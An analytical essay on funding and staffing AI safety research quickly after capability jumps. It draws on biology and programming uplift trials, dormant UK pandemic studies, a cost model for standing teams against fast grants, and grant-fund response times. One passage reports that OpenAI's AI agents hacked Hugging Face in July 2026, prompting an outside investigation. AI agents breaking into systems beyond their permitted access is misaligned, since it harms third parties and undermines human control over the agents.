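Many people worry that AI models could help someone without training to make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this worry in a real laboratory. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions each. They randomly assigned 76 people to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

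The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus that researchers commonly use as a lab tool. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI. Before the participants began, the team registered completion of all three tasks as its main outcome.

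Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not significant. On cell growing alone, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. This just missed significance, with a P value of 0.059, which is the probability of a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour if AI made no difference. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025).

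A team without a registered plan could have presented that last figure as its main finding and claimed that AI helps novices grow human cells. That may be true, but growing cells was one of four secondary tasks, and the actual team analysed each task for two sets of participants. Because the plan was public, readers can see this and treat the result as something to test in another study.

The main result is also easy to overstate in the other direction. The team chose the trial's size expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis added afterwards that pooled all the tasks, the team's best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a fairly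 large one.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a computer-based study from the same month, gives a very different impression. It found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The tasks involved no laboratory work, so both results can be right. But someone in a hurry would be much more likely to run the computer-based version, and a reader could mistake its result for one about making viruses. Szollosi and colleagues have a point here, because the choice of task probably mattered more than anything a registered analysis plan could control.

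### A trial of experienced programmers

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, instead studied how much AI speeds up skilled programmers. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers completed 246 real tasks between February and June 2025. Before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for a task, they described it and forecast how long it would take. This order kept them from saving the tasks that suited AI for when they could use it.

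In METR's study, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and even afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning forecast even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively. If METR had only asked the developers, it would have had an answer within days, but that answer would have been that AI sped them up when it had slowed them down.

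The size of the slowdown depends on the analysis. Comparing average times gives 34%, while adjusting for how hard each task was gives 19%. The tasks randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be slightly harder, which METR could tell from forecasts the developers had made beforehand. The adjustment is sensible, and readers have more reason to trust it because those forecasts already existed.

### When the models have moved on

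Newer models were available by the time either team published. The developers in METR's study mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic had released the next generation before the paper appeared in July 2025. In the biology trial, OpenAI's GPT-5 arrived 15 days before the laboratory work ended, and the paper came out almost six months after that. Measured by useful days, both studies were worth little when they were published. Preregistration does nothing to fix this problem, which is the most serious objection to careful study after a capability jump.

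Dropping preregistration wouldn't have made the biology trial much faster. The trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and then nearly six months of analysis and writing, and the registered plan can account for only a small part of that time. The team saved some time by registering its detailed statistical plan after the trial had started, while the analysts still didn't know who was in which group.

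Supporters of careful study reply that a sound method can be repeated on newer models, with the first result as a baseline. METR tried this in August 2025, when it began a second experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together supplied more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
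| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The new data suggest that the returning developers went from a slowdown to a speed-up in about half a year. METR considers these data unreliable because by then many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers. The experiment therefore probably missed the people and tasks that gained most from AI, and METR thinks the true speed-up is likely larger than its estimates.

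So the reply holds only while people will still join the group that works without the new model, and recruiting them becomes harder as models improve. METR's proposed remedies include running shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and giving every developer the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding work back, but would lose the realism that made the first trial valuable.

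METR has meanwhile also returned to surveys, and in its May 2026 survey the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff, who presumably remember the first trial's results, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group.

The biology trial may be easier to repeat. Only 4 of the 76 people in its internet group admitted using AI, although recruits may be less willing to go without it now. The team also knows how rarely novices finish, so it could choose a better sample size. By a standard approximation, the trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as before, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2%. Recruiting and supervising 500 novices in a laboratory takes months of preparation, even if a funder approves the money quickly.

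## The case for funding teams and protocols in advance

Standing capacity means staff, access agreements and protocols that a funder pays for before anyone needs them. Its supporters think that money offered after a jump in capability arrives too late, however quickly the funder decides. To test an unreleased model, or a version without safety filters, a research group has to hire people with the right skills, agree terms with the developer and settle its methods. If the work concerns weapons, staff may also need security clearance. Any of these steps can take longer than approving a grant.

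The earlier calculation of useful days assumed that researchers could start as soon as the funder said yes. Adding time for preparation gives:

useful days = lifetime of the model − decision time − preparation − length of the study

The table below keeps the 21-day study and assumes, for illustration, that a new team needs 90 days to prepare.

| Arrangement | Useful days, 120-day model | Useful days, 75-day model |
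|---|---|---|
| New team, decision in 5 days | 4 | 0 |
| New team, instant decision | 9 | 0 |
| Standing team that starts within 3 days | 96 | 51 |
| Fast grant in 5 days, no preparation needed | 94 | 49 |

If preparation takes 90 days, a faster funding decision hardly helps. But researchers who can test the public version of a model with tools they already have do almost as well with a fast grant as a standing team would. The argument for paying in advance therefore applies mainly to studies that need private access, rare skills or a large team.

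### Britain's dormant pandemic studies

The best precedent comes from influenza research. When a new strain of flu spread in 2009, British funders hurried to fund studies of it. Simpson, Beever and colleagues (2019) report in *The UK's pandemic influenza research portfolio* that some of these studies still finished too late to have much early effect on patients' care. But researchers who already had funding from 2008 published a study within weeks of the country's first two cases.

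In 2012 the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), a government funder, paid for a set of studies of the next flu pandemic. The researchers obtained permissions, arranged how they would collect data and ran pilots where useful. Then they put the studies on standby, which they called hibernation. In 2018 they were asked to adapt the studies to other new infections.

*The UK hibernated pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers had activated eight of the nine studies for COVID-19 by the spring of 2020.

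| Study | Purpose | What changed for COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| FluTEST | Survey public knowledge and behaviour | Nothing substantial |
| UKOSS | Follow pregnant women in hospital | Recorded COVID-19 infections |
| FLU-CATs | Check tools for deciding whom family doctors should send to hospital | Added telephone consultations |
| PAINTED | Find the best way to sort emergency patients by urgency | Covered all pandemic respiratory infections and added ambulance services |
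| EAVE | Measure how well vaccines and antiviral drugs work | Added patients and several kinds of health record |
| RTM | Predict the course of an epidemic | Predicted demand for intensive care |
| ASAP | Test the steroid dexamethasone in hospital patients | Became one arm of the RECOVERY trial |
| ISARIC protocol | Collect standard data and samples from hospital patients | No changes listed |
| PIPS | Measure infection through a household health survey | Never started |

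Simpson and colleagues give an activation time only for RECOVERY, the dexamethasone trial. It recruited its first patient within two weeks of the World Health Organization (WHO) declaring a pandemic on 11 March 2020. By June it had shown that dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen. Other studies took more work to activate. The PAINTED team needed a new ethics review, which the authorities expedited. The EAVE team was still seeking ethical and privacy permissions for its changes, so describing that study as "activated" overstates its progress.

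The people who ran these studies wrote this account, and one of them had chaired the NIHR board for pandemic influenza research. They wrote it in the first weeks of the pandemic, so they could show that most of the studies had started, but not yet how much the results mattered.

It is also unclear how much of RECOVERY's speed came from the dormant trial. Its hospitals were preparing to test the antiviral drug Kaletra as well as dexamethasone, but none of the nine dormant studies was a trial of Kaletra. If RECOVERY could add Kaletra about as quickly as dexamethasone, Britain's existing network of research hospitals and staff probably mattered more than the dormant plan. That would be a stronger argument for funding people in advance than for funding any particular protocol.

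### Keeping a study ready

The dormant studies needed regular attention. Simpson and colleagues report that hospital administrators repeatedly tried to close studies that had no patients, because their systems had no category for a study on standby. The FLU-CATs team had built its study on a medical records system that fewer doctors used over time, so it had to add a second one. The ASAP team rehearsed the start of its trial and found that it needed deputies for key staff, including the chief investigator.

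Some teams stayed ready by doing ordinary work. FLU-CATs ran each winter in 5 to 20 doctors' practices, and UKOSS studied the Zika virus while it waited.

PIPS shows how preparation can fail. The study relied on the Health Survey for England, whose staff collect blood samples from households. In 2019, Simpson and colleagues pointed out that PIPS would work only if the survey continued during a pandemic. In 2020, the survey cancelled its fieldwork because of social distancing. An AI research team would have the same weakness if its access agreement let the developer suspend access during an emergency.

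AI protocols would probably also go out of date sooner. The flu studies were on standby for about eight years, while ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months. By November, tests written in March might no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

### A protocol written for an unknown disease

ISARIC, an international network of researchers who study severe new infections, dealt with part of this problem with a protocol that does not name a disease. The protocol sets out which data and samples hospitals should collect from patients with any such infection, using standard forms. *Long Covid in adults discharged from UK hospitals after Covid-19* dates the protocol to 2012, and *Liver injury in hospitalized patients with COVID-19* notes that the WHO's ethics committee approved it in April 2013.

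British researchers activated the protocol on 17 January 2020, two weeks before the UK confirmed its first cases. By the end of March they had recruited more than 3,250 patients and were sending automated analyses to the government's scientific advisers. About 260 British hospitals eventually took part, and *Distinct clinical symptom patterns in patients hospitalised with COVID-19* used data from 59,011 patients. By June 2022 the international database held records on more than 900,000 people in 64 countries.

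The protocol was suited to studying who falls seriously ill and what happens to them, questions that stay much the same from one disease to the next. It could not show whether a treatment worked, because the researchers observed patients without assigning treatments at random.

AI researchers could write a protocol in advance for investigating any surprising model. It might list the settings to record, the logs to keep and the simple checks to run first. This would let separate groups combine their results. Researchers would still have to design tests for whatever was new about the model.

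### Redwood Research and Resolution

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had staff available when a company needed them. Over several days in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped conduct an independent investigation. This was a security incident rather than a capability jump, but it gave outside investigators just as little time to prepare.

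Redwood already had years of funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. In 2021 the funder recommended four grants totalling $9.42 million to Redwood, then a new organisation, and in 2022 it recommended another $10.7 million over 18 months. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports a further $36 million in November 2025, eight months before the incident. By September 2026, Coefficient's staff had recommended more than $70 million for the next two years.

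Open Philanthropy described the earlier grants as general support for AI safety research, not as payment for an emergency team. The Redwood case therefore shows that it helps to have experienced people already on salary, but it doesn't show how well a team kept on standby would work. It also doesn't show that nobody else could have done the work. OpenAI chose which groups to bring in, so a newcomer with a fast grant would still have needed an invitation.

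Coefficient has since promised much more money to a nonprofit called Resolution. Pirate Wires (2026) reported in July that Resolution, founded the month before, had secured a commitment of $160 million. Resolution says that $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and how much computing it needs. It plans to study, partly with AI's help, how to be more confident that an advanced AI system will do what people intend.

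The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund allows up to ten weeks to decide on at most £200,000, so a larger grant does not have to take longer. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve another grant, of $10 million, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute. Coefficient also argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. The condition on Resolution's last $52 million suggests that hiring is uncertain even for a group that can pay well above usual nonprofit salaries.

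Resolution's main job is long-term research, though, so it would add capacity for urgent investigations only if its staff were willing to interrupt that research when a surprisingly capable model appeared.

### What a standing team costs

A standing team costs money even in a year without a jump, while a funder can keep a reserve for fast grants in the bank. The break-even comparison below is an illustration, and its figures are assumptions rather than estimates:

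- A retained team of five costs $2 million a year and has a 60% chance of producing a useful answer in time after each jump.
- The reserve pays for ten grants of $50,000 after each jump, or $500,000 in total. The AI company Thinking Machines offers up to this amount per project, in computing credits, in Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026).
- The ten grants together have a 20% chance of producing a useful answer in time if the study needs private access, and a 50% chance if public access is enough.
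- A timely answer is worth $5 million to society.

Suppose J jumps occur each year and the study needs private access. In millions of dollars, the net yearly benefits are:

retained team = J × 0.6 × 5 − 2 = 3J − 2

fast-grant reserve = J × (0.2 × 5 − 0.5) = 0.5J

The team and the reserve are equally good when J = 0.8, so the team is the better choice if there are more than about four jumps every five years. If public access is enough, the reserve's benefit rises to 2J, and the team is better only if there are more than two jumps a year.

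This counts the team's whole cost as emergency spending. If the funder would have paid for three-quarters of the team's work anyway, as ordinary research, keeping the team ready costs only $500,000 a year.

| Yearly cost of readiness | Break-even, private access needed | Break-even, public access enough |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 jumps a year | 2 jumps a year |
| $500,000 | 0.2 jumps a year | 0.5 jumps a year |

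The result thus ranges from one jump every five years to two a year, depending mostly on whether the team has useful work to do between jumps. If an answer is worth half as much, $2.5 million, the first figure in the table rises from 0.8 to about 1.3.

The comparison favours the team in one respect, by assuming its chance is 60% whatever the surprise is. A team hired to study cyberattacks may have little to offer when a model is unexpectedly good at biology, whereas a funder can give reserve money to whoever knows the subject.

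### Who gets to investigate

Established teams may also overlook what newcomers notice. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, outsiders rather than ARC Prize showed how much the software around a model affects its score. Funders are more likely to support someone who tries an unusual approach if they give ten small grants to different groups.

Secure funding might help established researchers take more risks, unless they expect the funder to favor safe projects when renewing their grants. The AI safety researcher Dan Braun argues that job and funding incentives already work against ambitious research (*Dan Braun's Shortform*, 2026), though this is his impression rather than a measurement.

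Paying in advance also means that funders choose investigators long before anyone knows what they will investigate. Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety and related work in 2026, and is currently Resolution's only funder. A typical Coefficient grant needs active approval from just one person besides the staff member who investigated it. This speeds up decisions, but two people may largely determine whether a group is ready for the next jump in capability.

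Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has said there is plenty of room for other funders and that Coefficient is unlikely to be "overwhelmingly dominant" (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Resolution wants to raise money from several sources later, and its grant includes a small budget for regranting to researchers elsewhere. These plans would spread funding decisions more widely, but Coefficient's choices will probably have great influence for some time.

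### Money that depends on AI companies

Much of the money for examining AI companies comes, or may soon come, from people who own shares in them. Stan (2026) warns in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of leading AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth.

Most of Coefficient's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to Pollard, the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit from it personally. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, worth about $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

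One danger is a fall in AI share prices. A funder with half its money in AI shares would lose 40% of its budget if those shares fell by 80%. Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely such a fall is within two years. One commenter reported a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that safety funding might matter less after such a fall, presumably because AI progress would have slowed.

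A capability jump would more often raise AI share prices than lower them, so funders whose wealth depends on those shares might have the most money just when there is a new model to investigate. But if an accident or a damaging discovery makes those prices fall, funders will have less money when more investigators are needed.

The other danger is a conflict of interest. An investigator who finds a serious flaw in a company's model could reduce the wealth that pays for the investigator's own work. Moving shares into a nonprofit removes the owners' personal gain, but the nonprofit still has less to give if the share price falls. When Smith asked Berger about the impression that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger rejected it. The investigation of OpenAI's agents doesn't show whether this conflict affects Coefficient's funding, because OpenAI is Anthropic's competitor. A harder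 test would be whether a Coefficient-funded group could publish a damaging finding about Anthropic and keep its funding.

A funder can reduce both dangers by setting aside several years of a team's costs in cash when it makes the grant, although it could then afford fewer teams. Government money, such as the NIHR used for its dormant studies, is less tied to the price of AI shares. But Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and without experienced staff they would lose the main advantage of paying in advance.

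## How well fast funds for AI safety have worked

AI safety funders use "fast" to mean different things. Some answer within a week of receiving an application, while others promise an answer within weeks of a deadline that may be months away. Few publish how long their applicants waited, so outsiders often have to compare the promise with the date the funder announced its winners.

### Promised and actual speed

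BlueDot Impact's fund, which made the 77 small grants mentioned earlier, is the quickest with published figures. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* page reports $4.3 million awarded in 1,359 grants for AI safety and biosecurity, or about $3,200 each. Applicants can ask for up to $20,000, spend about 15 minutes on the form and get a decision in 5 days on average. BlueDot was aiming for around five working days when the programme was much smaller, so growth doesn't seem to have slowed its decisions.

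Some applicants may wait much longer than the average, though. If a fund answered 95% of applicants in 3 days and the other 5% in 43 days, its average would still be 5 days. BlueDot gives neither the median nor the number of applications. It also pays only after the recipient has submitted a claim and staff have finished any checks, and it doesn't publish how long that takes. A researcher who needs the money to pay for access to a model therefore can't start on the day of the decision.

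Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, used the word "fast" much more loosely. Its *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) page, published on 22 May 2024, announced grants for "systemic" AI safety, meaning research on protecting the hospitals, banks and other systems in which people use AI, but researchers could not yet apply. The call opened on 15 October and ran for six weeks, according to *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme* (2024). Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* lists a deadline of 26 November, decisions by the end of January 2025 and funding in February.

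A researcher who had a project ready on the day of the announcement had to wait 146 days to apply and up to 108 more for an answer. By October the programme had dropped the word "fast" from its name.

Careful selection accounted for much of the later delay. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes more than 300 applications, which more than 150 outside reviewers cut to 82. An expert panel then assessed these, and the institute chose 20. It had published the list of winners by 25 April 2025, 150 days after the deadline, though the winners may have heard much sooner.

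The UK government promised to announce successful projects from the AI Security Institute's next scheme, the Challenge Fund, within 12 weeks of its opening on 5 March 2025. That period ended on 28 May, but the institute scheduled another webinar for applicants on 12 June. Either the 12 weeks applied to each application separately or the timetable slipped. The institute does not seem to have published how long decisions took.

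OpenAI launched its $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants in December 2023, funded partly by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million and were for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* announcement promised an answer within four weeks of the application deadline, which was 18 February 2024 according to Northwestern University's *OpenAI* notice. It is unclear whether OpenAI kept this promise, but even if it did, someone who applied at the launch could have waited about three months.

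The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) puts the acceptance rate below 2%, which means more than 50 applications for every grant. If each application took ten hours to write, researchers spent more than 500 hours on applications for every project funded. Much of that time could otherwise have gone to safety research.

The AI Safety Fund, which the large AI companies and several charities set up in October 2023, had the longest gap between closing a call for proposals and announcing the grantees. Its second call closed in January 2025 (Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*), and the Forum announced the grantees on 11 December, more than ten months later. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that were chosen from over 100 proposals and had together received more than $5 million.

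Some of the delay may have come from a change in who ran the fund rather than from review. The Meridian Institute, which ran it, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, took over. The grantees may also have known about their grants for months, since the announcement mentions money they had already received. Even so, several projects test how dangerous current models are, and a proposal written in January 2025 would have needed updating by December.

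A few other funds are quicker, or say they are. Thinking Machines runs Tinker, a service for training models whose weights are public, and gives researchers credits to use it. Ordinary research credits start at $5,000, and the company promises to try to respond to applications within a week at any time of year (Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* announcement). Applications for its safety credits, worth up to $50,000, were due by 25 September 2026, and the company promised to review them within a week of that deadline (Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grants*). An applicant who was ready at the launch on 24 August would have waited up to 39 days. The credits also don't help anyone test a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

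The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from several donors and aims to act quickly on opportunities. Its page on Manifund, a website through which donors fund projects, is titled *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* and reports that it has raised more than $30 million and committed more than 150 grants. Manifund's post *Find funding fast* recommends both AISTOF and BlueDot for their speed. According to the post, Leo Gao asked Manifund for help with a programme of small grants, launched it that day and soon made ten grants of $10,000 each. None of this shows how long applicants wait for a decision, so the evidence that these programmes are fast rests on reputation.

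| Fund | Size of grant | Promised answer | Published evidence of actual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | About 5 working days | 5 days on average |
| UK systemic safety grants | Up to £200,000 | 66 days after the deadline | Winners public within 150 days of the deadline |
| UK Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 | 12 weeks | None |
| OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants | $100,000 to $2 million | 4 weeks after the deadline | None |
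| AI Safety Fund, second call | About $450,000 on average | – | Winners public 10 to 11 months after the deadline |
| Thinking Machines research credits | From $5,000 | About a week | None |
| Thinking Machines safety credits | Up to $50,000 | A week after the deadline | None |
| AISTOF | About $100,000 on average through Manifund | – | None |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2022–23 | About $35,000 on average | No guarantee | Median of 29 days |

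The only programmes in the table that promise to answer any application within about a week offer fairly small sums or computing credits. These are enough to run a public model many times, but not to pay a team for several months.

### Why a fund slows down as it becomes known

The Long-Term Future Fund is the best-documented example of a fund that tried to stay open and quick for years. It began in 2017 and became a common source of first grants for people entering AI safety. By the time it closed in August 2026, it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to its parent organisation, EA Funds.

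In 2020 the fund ran three grant rounds, received 211 applications and funded 34 of them. A new chair, appointed in 2021, let people apply at any time, partly to reach projects that funders with fixed rounds would miss. In the year to March 2023 the fund received 878 applications and funded 263.

Half of the applicants between January 2022 and April 2023 had an answer within 29 days. The average wait over the fund's whole history was 54 days. The two periods aren't strictly comparable, but an average so far above the median usually means that a few applicants waited a very long time. The fund began to warn applicants that it might not answer by the date they needed, and suggested that they also apply elsewhere.

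The fund's managers mostly worked three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs, and EA Funds had only one full-time employee. With fixed rounds, the managers could set aside a busy fortnight, but now they had hundreds of separate deadlines to track. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors, collapsed in November 2022, more people applied and each decision became harder as money in the field grew scarce.

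A simple queue shows why the delays can grow so quickly. Suppose applications arrive at random, one reviewer deals with them in order, and some take longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from application to answer is:

average wait in weeks = 1 ÷ (applications the fund can handle per week − applications that arrive per week)

The Long-Term Future Fund's applications rose from about 4 a week to about 17. If, as an assumption, a fund can handle 18 a week, the formula gives these waits:

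| Applications per week | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 4 | Half a day |
| 9 | 0.8 days |
| 15 | 2.3 days |
| 17 | 7 days |
| 17.5 | 14 days |

The average wait triples when applications rise from 15 to 17 a week, an increase of only 13%, because a reviewer who is nearly always busy has little spare time to catch up after a bad week. Above 18 applications a week, the average wait never stabilizes. At 20, the backlog grows by two applications every week, and after a year a new applicant has nearly six weeks of work ahead of them.

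Real funds have several reviewers and don't answer applications in strict order. Managers tend to settle the easy cases first, which keeps the median response time low while harder ones wait. Even so, a fund can look quick for years and then slow down sharply without anyone working less.

Success makes a fast fund more likely to slow down. When researchers hear that it answers within days, more of them apply, and answers take longer until some people stop applying. To stay quick as it grows, a fund has to add reviewers, spend less time on each application, or limit who applies.

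A capability jump would lengthen a fund's queue further, because many researchers would apply in the same week. A fund that can handle 18 applications a week would need about five and a half weeks to clear 100 that arrived at once, even if nobody else applied. Fast Grants received 4,000 applications in its first week. A funder who wants to answer within days after a jump therefore needs reviewers who can drop other work for a week or two. Its average response time in a quiet month is weak evidence of whether it has such reviewers.

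Sources disagree somewhat about how much a shortage of reviewers matters. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide, says the field doesn't have enough grantmakers. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the Long-Term Future Fund's last head doubts that a lack of time to evaluate grants is the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. On this view, noticing important ideas that others have missed is harder, and people who only review grants may lose the knowledge they need to do it.

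These views concern somewhat different problems. A large donor choosing what the field should work on next year needs judgement more than staff time, whereas someone seeking $5,000 to test a newly released model needs a competent person to read the application within two days.

### Fixed rounds and the fund's successor

In early 2025 the Long-Term Future Fund tried going back to fixed rounds, partly so that applicants would know when to expect an answer. Applications were due by 15 February, decisions by 31 March and most payments by the end of April. Late applications would wait for the next round, probably a few months later.

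Funding rounds with predictable decision dates can still be slow. If rounds came every three months and decisions took 44 days from the deadline, as planned for that first round, someone who applied at a random time would wait about 90 days on average and 135 at worst. A researcher planning a year's work can apply just before a deadline and wait only the 44 days, but one responding to an unexpected jump in capability can't choose when the need for funding arises.

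The fund kept a fast track for urgent applications but warned that it would apply a substantially higher bar to them. This seems a sensible way to keep every applicant from claiming urgency, but it also means an urgent project has to be better than an ordinary one to get the same money. The higher bar is hard to justify for a study that loses most of its value in three months, unless urgent applications are worse or reviewers have much less time to find their faults.

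When the managers closed the fund, they said that other funders had moved into the field and that they had other work they thought more valuable. They had also found that the grants they were most excited about often caused legal trouble for their host organisation. Slowness was not the main reason they gave.

The managers had about $3.7 million left. They decided to spend three-quarters of it on existing applications and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform started by Oliver Habryka, and give the rest to the Transformative AI Fund. Lightcone Commons accepts applications at any time but plans to pay out roughly every three months, so applicants may have to wait for the next round, as they do with other funds that pay in rounds.

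The Transformative AI Fund opened on 11 August 2026 with full-time staff, which should remove one cause of its predecessor's delays, but it warned at launch that answers would be slower for the first few months. EA Funds promised figures on reply times in a first quarterly report before the end of 2026, but apparently had not published one by early December. Donors can't yet tell whether the new fund is faster than the old one. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page for donors says that the organisation has not evaluated the new fund and that its favourable 2023 view of the old one doesn't carry over.

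### Whether quick decisions choose worse projects

Whether slower review picks better projects, as critics of fast funding often assume, depends on how well reviewers can tell good projects from bad ones. The best evidence on this comes from medical research.

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 NIH applications following the agency's usual procedure. On average, two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer than scores for two different applications.

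That result probably makes reviewers look worse than they are. The NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so none of them was likely to be terrible. Reviewers may still agree on which bad proposals to reject, even if they can't agree on which good ones are best.

*Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015), which covers more than 130,000 funded NIH grants, reached a more favourable conclusion about peer review. Projects with review scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after adjusting for the researcher's record and institution. But *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the grants with the best scores and found that score differences within this group poorly predicted how productive the projects would be.

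These studies suggest that review can remove weak proposals but is poor at ranking strong ones. If so, a quick fund could reject the clearly weak applications, choose among the others without much debate, and lose fairly little. However, both analyses of outcomes counted publications and citations, and a prompt, reliable answer about one AI model might earn few citations even if it was what a government needed.

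A rough calculation shows how accuracy and speed trade off. Assume that the scores of any two reviewers correlate at 0.2, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If a fund averages the scores of k reviewers, the correlation between that average and the verdict of an unlimited number of reviewers is:

accuracy = √(0.2k ÷ (1 + 0.2(k − 1)))

For the earlier example of a 120-day model and a 21-day study, multiplying this accuracy by the number of useful days gives a crude measure of value:

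| Arrangement | Accuracy | Useful days | Accuracy × useful days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, answer in 5 days | 0.45 | 94 | 42 |
| Three reviewers, answer in 14 days | 0.65 | 85 | 56 |
| Ten reviewers, answer in 70 days | 0.85 | 29 | 25 |

The best option is three reviewers and two weeks to decide, even if reviewers agree much more closely, with a correlation of 0.5. If reviewers didn't agree at all, as in the NIH experiment, extra reviewing would add nothing, and the fund should answer as soon as it can.

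The calculation assigns no value to a project picked at random. If ordinary projects have some value, speed matters more. The calculation also assumes that a large enough group of reviewers would be right, which is doubtful for unusual ideas. But the result suggests that taking 14 days to answer instead of 5 is acceptable if the fund uses some of the extra time to get a second and third opinion.

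A long wait also doesn't show that anyone reviewed an application carefully. By 2023, a single manager evaluated most applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, and the chair looked over the decision. Applicants spent much of those weeks waiting for someone to start reading. The UK's systemic safety grants also took months, but far more people read each proposal.

Acceptance rates don't show how well the funds worked either. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 16% of applications in 2020 and 30% in the year to March 2023, the UK scheme about 7%, and OpenAI fewer than 2%. The Long-Term Future Fund may have lowered its standards, or it may have had more money and stronger applicants. A very low rate like OpenAI's may only mean that a famous company offering a lot of money attracted thousands of speculative applications.

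### Choosing people the funder knows

Much of a grantmaker's work is judging the applicant. *What's wrong with grantmaking* lists typical questions, such as how competent the person is, what their references say and how strongly former colleagues endorse them. Answering these questions about a stranger takes days of emails and calls, but a grantmaker who has worked with the applicant may already know the answers. Relying on acquaintances is therefore one of the easiest ways to decide quickly.

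Several AI safety funds openly favor people in their networks. BlueDot says that people from its own courses and the wider AI safety community are more likely to get a grant, and it has sometimes approached people to encourage them to apply. The research nonprofit FAR.AI considers only researchers nominated by experts because it has too few people to evaluate open applications, according to its *Grantmaking* page. The AI Safety Fund gave its first round of grants to researchers it had invited, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. AISTOF had no application form in early 2025, according to a draft profile from Manifold Markets (2025) that is marked as out of date. Instead, its manager contacted promising people, or they contacted the manager.

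In regranting, a donor gives trusted individuals a budget to spend on their own judgement. *Find funding fast* describes a $1 million funding round in which three of Manifund's regrantors serve as the initial reviewers. A regrantor who knows the subject can approve a good project quickly, but may also approve a friend's mediocre project without noticing that the friendship influenced the decision.

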